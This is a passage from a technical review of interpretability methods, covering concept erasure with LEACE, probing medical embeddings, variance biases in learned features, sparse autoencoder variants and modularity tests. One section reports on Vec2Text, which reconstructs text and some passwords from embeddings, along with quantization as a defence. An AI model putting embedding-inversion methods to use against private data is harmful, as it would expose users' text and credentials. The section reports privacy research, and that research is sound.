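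The team also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of seven language models. In LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while an eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24. Removing random directions had no effect. In Pythia 6.9B, LEACE raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57, above the 2.66 of a model that uses only token frequencies. Losing part-of-speech information cannot alone explain a loss higher than that of a model that ignores context, so even LEACE must have disturbed something else in Pythia.

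### Erasing the source or language of a document

Linear erasure can be useful without removing every trace of a property. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) used LEACE on text embeddings that grouped documents by source or language instead of content.

Suppose a German court summary has the vector c + o and its French translation c − o, where c represents the case and o the language. If c and o are at right angles and have squared lengths of 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, the two versions have an inner product of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Two German summaries of unrelated cases have an inner product of about 0.4, so a search for the translation returns the wrong case. Removing o changes these inner products to 0.6 for the translation and about 0 for the unrelated case.

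The team tested ten embedding models. Recall@1 is the share of searches in which the matching document comes first. Purity measures how much of each cluster belongs to a single topic.

| Task | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering bills and newspaper articles (purity) | GIST-small | 0.380 | 0.549 |
| Clustering bills and newspaper articles (purity) | E5-base | 0.240 | 0.375 |
| US court cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia (recall@1) | E5-base | 0.188 | 0.341 |
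| Swiss court cases, German and French (recall@1) | E5-base | 0.178 | 0.748 |
| Swiss court cases, German and French (recall@1) | MiniLM | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| Swiss court cases, French and Italian (recall@1) | E5-base | 0.821 | 0.979 |

The small gain for MiniLM suggests that erasure helps only if the model already represents the same case similarly in both languages. The gains were larger where the first principal component explained more of the variance (r = 0.79). For the German and French summaries, that component separated the two languages almost perfectly. But removing principal components gave less consistent gains than LEACE and clearly harmed performance on a standard benchmark. The LEACE erasers caused no such harm, even on collections they had not been fitted to.

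The method needs a label for every document. It did not help with English news articles from dozens of sources, many with only a few articles each. Fan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which erasing language gave mixed results. The method can also remove content, because if bills and newspapers cover different subjects, part of the difference between their mean embeddings reflects subject matter.

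These improvements show that source and language no longer dominate the similarities between documents, but a non-linear classifier might still be able to tell German from French.

### Patient attributes that PCA did not show

An auditor may also miss a property because it never appeared in the decomposition. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues examined six models trained on X-rays and text in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025). They plotted the first two principal components and coloured the points by the patients' sex, race and age, but none of the three showed a clear pattern.

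They then trained classifiers to predict these attributes from the complete image vectors. The table gives the AUC for a linear probe and for a network with one hidden layer.

| Model | Sex, linear | Sex, network | Race, linear | Race, network | Age, linear | Age, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Biovil | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
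| Biovil-t | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| CheXzero | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

In MedImageInsight and CXR-CLIP, a linear probe finds the patient's sex almost without error, so a direction for it exists but lies mostly outside the first two components. In MedCLIP, the linear probe is barely better than chance, but the network reaches 0.94. A linear audit seems to miss this information, although some of the linear probes may have been poorly fitted; Biovil's score of 0.45 for race is below chance.

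The team also compared the average vectors of patient groups coordinate by coordinate. The differences were small and spread over many coordinates, so Sourget and colleagues suggest that correcting such biases may require more global techniques than changing a few dimensions. But a single direction can involve every coordinate, and LEACE could remove the linear information about sex by deleting just one direction. The team adds that successfully predicting these attributes does not prove that the models use them to diagnose disease.

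### Recovering the text itself

The most demanding recovery test is to reconstruct the input text. Morris and colleagues developed Vec2Text to do this. A language model first guesses the text from its embedding. The encoder then embeds the guess, and a second step uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the wording. Vec2Text repeats the correction up to 50 times and can keep several candidate texts along the way. It requires the ability to run the encoder but not access to its weights.

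In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with the published models. BLEU measures the overlap of short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. The first three rows are for 32-token passages and the GTR encoder, and the last is for passages of about 81 tokens and an OpenAI encoder.

| Setting | BLEU, original | BLEU, repeated | Exact matches, original | Exact matches, repeated |
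|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 31.9 | 31.4 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 84.6 | 40.6% | 59.1% |
| 50 corrections, several candidates | 97.3 | 98.5 | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| The same for longer passages | 55.0 | 54.3 | 8.0% | 8.1% |

The team used the original weights, so the agreement confirms how well these models work but doesn't show that training new ones would give the same result. The method is also less robust than its best result suggests. On biomedical texts from the BioASQ collection, BLEU was 22.8 in the original study and 8.6 in the repetition. The reconstruction model for the OpenAI encoder, trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, did worse on 32-token passages than on 81-token ones. Shorter passages should be easier to encode, so this failure probably comes from the reconstruction model rather than the embeddings. A failed reconstruction is therefore weak evidence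 that the text is missing from the embedding.

Vec2Text can fill gaps with likely wording, so an exact match doesn't prove that the vector alone determines every word. Passwords are harder to guess this way. Seputis and colleagues recovered 36% of easy passwords such as "sandy13", 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones from OpenAI embeddings, but none from GTR embeddings.

Small changes to the vectors can prevent much of the reconstruction. Rounding each coordinate to 8 bits reduced BLEU from 59.1 to 19.0 on the ArguAna collection, while search quality stayed at 0.281. This rounding changes a coordinate by at most about 0.4% of the largest one. The SAEs that Park and colleagues trained on SimLM usually change a vector far more. A list of 32 well-labelled directions may be enough to identify a passage's topic, but the exact wording can depend on details the list leaves out.

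## Controlled tests: where visible structure and computation differ

An auditor has to find a direction before removing it, and most methods look for directions with high variance or low reconstruction error. These measures have some justification for word2vec, because its training objective specifies what the vectors' inner products should be. But end-to-end training sets a target only for the final output, so an intermediate vector can take any form that lets the later layers compute that output.

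For example, suppose training shrank the second coordinate of (3a, b) to b/10. The next layer could multiply it by 10 and keep the output the same, but b's share of the variance would fall from 10% to 0.1%. Later layers can also combine signals that are uninformative on their own. Four input bits determine whether their sum is odd, but a linear regression on the bits explains none of the variation in the answer. To measure how far variance and computation differ in practice, researchers need networks whose computations they know.

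### Two features learned equally well

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) trained networks to compute several independent features of an input, each through its own output. In the main experiment, the input was 32 bits. The easy output repeated one bit, and the hard output indicated whether the sum of four other bits was odd. A four-layer network learned both and made no mistakes on new inputs.

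The team then measured how much of the variance in the last layer before the outputs each feature explained, using a linear regression from the feature's value to the vector. For a feature that is present in a share p of the inputs, the result is

p(1 − p)‖δ‖² / total variance,

where δ is the difference between the average vectors with and without the feature. In the follow-up paper, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, put the easy feature's share at over 50% and the hard feature's at around 5%. Both outputs are linear functions of this layer, so a linear probe could recover both features perfectly.

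The network depends on the weak direction as much as on the strong one. When Lampinen and colleagues added a suitable multiple of a feature's δ to the vectors, the network's output for that feature flipped on every input and its output for the other feature did not change. The hard feature needed a smaller shift. This fits the variance figures, because a feature with a tenth of the variance has a δ only about a third as long.

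### Why the hard feature has less variance

One reason is that the network learns the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's variance keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The other reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. Take the simplest case, XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. A network could compute it with either of these pairs of units:

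| Bits | XOR | "Only the first", "only the second" | "At least one", "not both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

XOR equals the sum of the two units in the first design and the sum minus 1 in the second. In both designs, XOR explains only a third of the units' variance. The rest comes from differences between inputs with the same XOR, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first design.

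To include such by-products, Lampinen and colleagues counted all the variance that depends on the hard feature's four bits in any way. The gap remained when the network learned both features together, but it vanished when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some of those cases the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance. This count requires knowing which inputs the hard feature depends on, so an auditor usually can't repeat it on a real model.

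### Frequency, position and architecture

Features present in 10% of the inputs explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Part of this difference follows from the formula, in which the factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 for the rare features and 0.25 for the common ones. A rare feature with an equally long δ would therefore explain only 36% as much variance. The usual explanation, that rare features receive fewer training updates, doesn't account for the whole difference.

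In transformers that had to output eight features one after another, the earlier features generally accounted for more of the variance in the decoder's last layer. The number of possible answers also affected how much variance a feature accounted for. When the task was to analyse English sentences, a noun's identity accounted for much more variance in that layer than whether it was singular or plural.

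The preference for easy features has exceptions. ResNets, which have shortcut connections between layers, represented shape most strongly, although it was the hardest feature to learn. Image networks without these connections most strongly represented colour, the easiest feature. When each picture contained three objects and each feature had only two possible answers, both kinds of network favoured colour and texture over shape. In the networks with bit inputs, training with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout eventually made the hard feature slightly stronger than the easy one. An auditor therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming that strongly represented features are easy to learn. Similarly, Saunshi and colleagues found that the loss does not determine how useful an encoder's vectors are.

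### What PCA and similarity scores miss

In the main experiment, a plot of the first two principal components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, but doesn't show the hard feature. With only these two components, the network still got the easy output right every time, but its accuracy on the hard output stayed at chance until the team kept at least four components. Training the network on more easy features pushed the hard feature into even later components.

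Lampinen and colleagues expect SAEs to have a similar bias, because SAE training also minimises squared error, but they did not test any. An SAE's reconstruction could miss a feature that carries 5% of the variance and still explain the other 95%. The best SAE that Park and colleagues trained on SimLM explained 89%, so it could have missed a feature of that size.

Variance also distorts comparisons between models. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, computes the distance between every pair of inputs within each model and then correlates the two lists of distances. The models don't need the same coordinates, or even the same number of them. Suppose one model has the vectors (3a, b), a second computes only a, and a third computes only b. Over the four combinations of a and b, the first model's distances have a correlation of 0.998 with those of the a-only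 model and −0.44 with those of the b-only model. Judging by RSA, the first model would seem not to compute b at all.

Two models that compute the same function can also represent inputs differently. The representations in the two XOR designs have a correlation of −0.79, because each design gives identical vectors to the inputs that the other separates most.

Trained networks showed both effects. Lampinen and colleagues report that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard feature did not look especially similar to each other. Some networks that computed several hard features resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs more than they resembled each other. Using cosine instead of Euclidean distance gave qualitatively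 similar results.

A strong feature still has more influence on whatever someone later builds on the vectors, even if the original network used both features equally. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a new classifier on the network's vectors to predict a label that both features indicated equally well, the classifier relied mainly on the easy feature.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

The hard feature was at least represented linearly in the last layer, but a system can compute correctly without such a readable format at any intermediate step. Lampinen and colleagues show this in the 2025 paper using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Decrypting the result gives the correct answer.

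A simple scheme that handles only addition shows the idea. It encrypts a number between 0 and 96 by adding a secret random number and keeping the remainder after division by 97. With the secrets 40 and 71, the numbers 5 and 9 become 45 and 80. Their sum is 125, which leaves a remainder of 28. Someone who knows the secrets subtracts both from 28 to get −83, then adds 97 to get 14, the sum of 5 and 9. The numbers 45, 80 and 28 look random to anyone else. Full schemes can carry out any combination of additions and multiplications.

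PCA, RSA or a linear probe would find nothing useful in such intermediate values, although the computation depends on them at every step. This is a conceptual example, and Lampinen and colleagues did not train a network to encrypt anything. They note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses and suggest that similar practical limits may push trained networks towards simpler formats. The example shows that information used in a computation need not be visible to these methods, but it doesn't make hidden computation likely.

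### Circles and hierarchies

Some features cannot be captured by a single direction, even when nothing hides them. For example, when the months are arranged in a circle, an axis from winter to summer cannot separate spring from autumn.

An SAE can reconstruct the circle but tends to split it into separate features. Suppose the months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Four directions at right angles or opposite to each other reconstruct every month exactly, and each month's weights add up to 1.24 on average. With twelve directions, one per month, each month needs a single weight of 1, so the sparsity penalty is lower. The auditor gets twelve separate labels, and the calendar order appears only in the angles between the directions. The auditor can treat the whole plane as one feature, but then has to decide which directions belong together.

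Hierarchies cause a different problem. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, start from earlier evidence that networks represent broad and narrow concepts at right angles to each other, while concepts at the same level may overlap. Their method, MP-SAE, chooses directions one at a time. It takes the direction d that best matches the vector, subtracts the part of the vector along d,

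r ← r − (r · d)d,

and repeats the search on the remainder r.

Suppose the dictionary contains "dog" and "puppy", with a cosine of 0.8, and "beach", at right angles to both. A picture with the vector 4 × dog + 1 × beach has inner products of 4 with "dog", 3.2 with "puppy" and 1 with "beach". An encoder that keeps the two largest selects "dog" and "puppy" and misses "beach". MP-SAE selects "dog" first. The remainder has an inner product of 0 with "puppy" and 1 with "beach", so it selects "beach" next. An ordinary SAE can partly avoid this mistake by learning encoder weights that differ from its dictionary directions, but it still selects all the directions at once.

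Costa and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data with 11 broad concepts, three of which had three narrower concepts each. Ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs pulled the narrow concepts' directions towards the broad ones. A Matryoshka SAE kept broad and narrow directions separate but made narrow concepts under the same parent point away from each other. MP-SAE recovered both the relationship between broad and narrow concepts and the one among narrow concepts with the same parent, as long as the narrow concepts did not overlap too much.

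On four image models, including CLIP, MP-SAE explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active directions. Ordinary SAEs trained on CLIP's image and caption embeddings together mostly learned directions that responded to only images or only captions, while MP-SAE found many that responded to both. Costa and colleagues suspect that MP-SAE's early steps remove what is specific to images or captions. SpLiCE does something similar by subtracting separate means from the image and caption embeddings.

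The new assumption is that one can explain a vector step by step, with each step nearly at right angles to the earlier ones. The mathematics guarantees only that the remainder is at right angles to the latest direction, although in practice it was often nearly at right angles to all of them. Costa and colleagues warn that the assumption may suit flat or categorical concepts poorly. The better reconstruction also does not establish that the directions are correct, as the tests with random baselines showed.

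### Features that multiply

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, drop the assumption that features only add. An ordinary SAE can represent "Starbucks" as "star" plus "coffee", but then it can't distinguish the company from a text that merely mentions a star and some coffee. Or it can use a separate direction for "Starbucks", which hides the connection to the parts. PolySAE adds terms for pairs and triples of active features:

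x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ + Σᵢⱼₖ zᵢzⱼzₖdᵢⱼₖ.

With 16,384 features there are more than 130 million pairs, far too many to learn a separate direction for each. PolySAE therefore assumes that all these combinations go through a few shared dimensions, typically around 64. For GPT-2, this makes the SAE only about 3% larger.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three SAE designs for each. Both methods reconstructed their inputs about equally well. With PolySAE, classifiers that used a single feature scored an average of 8 points higher on F1, which combines precision and recall. The gain ranged from 12 points in GPT-2 to less than 1 point for the TopK design in Gemma-2-2B.

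PolySAE's gain depends partly on the limit to one feature. With five features, its lead in GPT-2 shrinks from 11–12 points to 2–5, and in Gemma the ordinary TopK SAE leads by 7 points. The gain seems to come more from concentrating information in fewer features than from adding information.

The evidence on feature combinations is mixed. Their strength is almost uncorrelated with how often the two features are active together (r = 0.06), so they are not just a record of frequent pairs. A language model rated 70,000 pairs and gave 12% a score above 0.9 for matching the combined meaning. In a steering test, adding the directions for "canada" and "oil" made GPT-2 complete a sentence about a pipeline with "Keystone XL". But the test added the two individual directions dᵢ and dⱼ, not the product term dᵢⱼ, so it does not show that the model multiplies features.

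Products could also help with circles. Since cos 2θ = cos² θ − sin² θ, a decoder with pairwise products can produce the faster waves in the geometry of the months from the basic circle. But it would still describe the circle itself with several separate directions.

### Low rank in the weights

The same doubts about squared error apply to a network's weights. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained small transformers to add, multiply and compute x² + y², all modulo 97. The tasks shared the transformer's layers, but each had its own linear output head. Xu trained 15 networks, using three sizes and five strengths of weight decay.

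Xu took the change in each weight matrix during training, kept only its 64 largest singular values and tested the resulting network. Compressing only the heads left accuracy above 99%, but compressing only the shared layers reduced it to between 3% and 87%. The drop was generally larger with stronger weight decay. With 50 singular values, the approximation still contained about 88% of the squared size of the changes, but accuracy was close to chance.

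The contrast between heads and shared layers is less sharp than it looks. A head with 97 possible answers has a rank of at most 97, so 64 singular values are about two thirds of the maximum, compared with half for the shared layers in the two smaller sizes and a quarter in the largest. Small errors in several layers can also build up when all the matrices are compressed together.

Xu restored 93–99% of the accuracy using five directions from a PCA of the weights over the whole of training. But each direction contains a number for every weight in the shared layers, and finding the directions requires copies of the network saved during training. A single direction of this size, the total change in the weights, would reproduce the final network exactly, so the five directions are not a simple description of what the network learned.

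These results concern weights, not embeddings, and a network with full-rank weights can still produce embeddings close to a low-dimensional space. They are relevant because an auditor who summarises embeddings by their leading components also assumes that the parts with the smallest squared size contribute least to the computation. In Xu's networks, that assumption failed at 88%.

Choosing directions by their effect worked better than choosing them by size. For each task, Xu removed the ten weight directions to which that task's loss was most sensitive. Removing the addition directions lowered addition accuracy by 10–35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other two tasks by at most 1 point.

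### Separate functions in shared neurons

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separate functions in a network's activations instead. They multiply each vector h by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks,

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest),

so that z_A serves one function and z_B another. Q can be a permutation, which only sorts the neurons into groups, a rotation, or an invertible matrix that is not too close to singular.

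A rotation may not be enough to separate two variables in an embedding. In the embedding (z + n, n) from the LEACE example, z lies along (1, 0) and n along (1, 1). These directions are not at right angles, so an invertible matrix can separate z and n completely, but no rotation can.

The causal test was on recurrent networks with 256 units that had learned 11 tasks from neuroscience. One task was to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and another was to report the stronger of two stimuli. Saha and colleagues set one block to zero at every time step, transformed the vector back and measured accuracy on both tasks. If removing each block harms only its own task, the result is a double dissociation. Its strength is

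smaller intended loss of accuracy − larger unintended loss,

or zero if this is negative. For example, if the intended losses are 60 and 50 points and the unintended ones 10 and 3, the strength is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

| Blocks | Networks with softplus units | Networks with tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons sorted by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best rotation found | 0.73 | 0.37 |
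| Best invertible matrix found | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Sorting the tanh neurons with a trained permutation instead gave only 0.08. A change of basis largely separates the two tasks in the tanh networks, but an auditor who looked only at single neurons would have concluded that the networks use the same computation for both. The tasks have no computation in common, so they are a favourable case.

Saha and colleagues separated the content of a picture from its artistic style in image models. They tested the separation on 100 scenes, each in 100 styles, by finding the 99 nearest neighbours of every picture. In the Swin-Base model, neighbours in the style block shared the picture's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content block. The ratio was 7 with a rotation and 1.1 with a permutation. The corresponding ratios for content were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. Language models gave similar results for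 grammar and meaning. ResNets were an exception, with poor results for style in every kind of block.

These retrieval tests show that the information is available in separate blocks, but not that the models use it separately. Finding Q also requires examples that vary in one respect and not the other, so the method can only confirm a division that someone already suspects. A flexible matrix might also create a division that the network does not have. Saha and colleagues tested on new data and report control experiments that count against this possibility.

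### Telling the method from the network

When PCA loses the hard feature or single neurons seem to do everything at once, the problem is the method, because another analysis of the same vectors finds what was missing. Other difficulties come from the network itself, and a better decomposition can describe them but not remove them. The network may compute a function in one of several incompatible ways, keep a redundant copy, or use the same directions for two tasks.

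| Finding | If the method is at fault | If it is a fact about the network | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property is absent from the leading components | Its direction has low variance | The output does not depend on it | Estimate δ from labelled examples, add it to the vectors and check for a change in the output |
| Two models have different geometry | They compute the same function in different ways | They compute different functions | Shift the same property in both models and compare the changes in their outputs |
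| No neuron has a single function | The functions lie along other axes | The functions share directions | Fit blocks with a rotation or an invertible matrix, then remove each block and measure both functions |
| Removing a direction has no effect | It was the wrong direction | The network has another copy, or does not use the property | Remove all the directions from which a probe can recover the property, alongside random ones |

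Interventions on directions found by PCA or an SAE inherit the bias of that method. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention on one mechanism can mask others, making that mechanism look like the only one. They recommend starting from a full description of the system's behaviour and asking which parts of the representation each behaviour depends on.

For an embedding, this means replacing every vector with its reconstruction and measuring each output separately. In the network with an easy and a hard feature, keeping two principal components gives separate accuracies of 100% and 50%, so the reconstruction has lost one of the two computations entirely. The average accuracy of about 75% could be mistaken for a moderate loss of quality.
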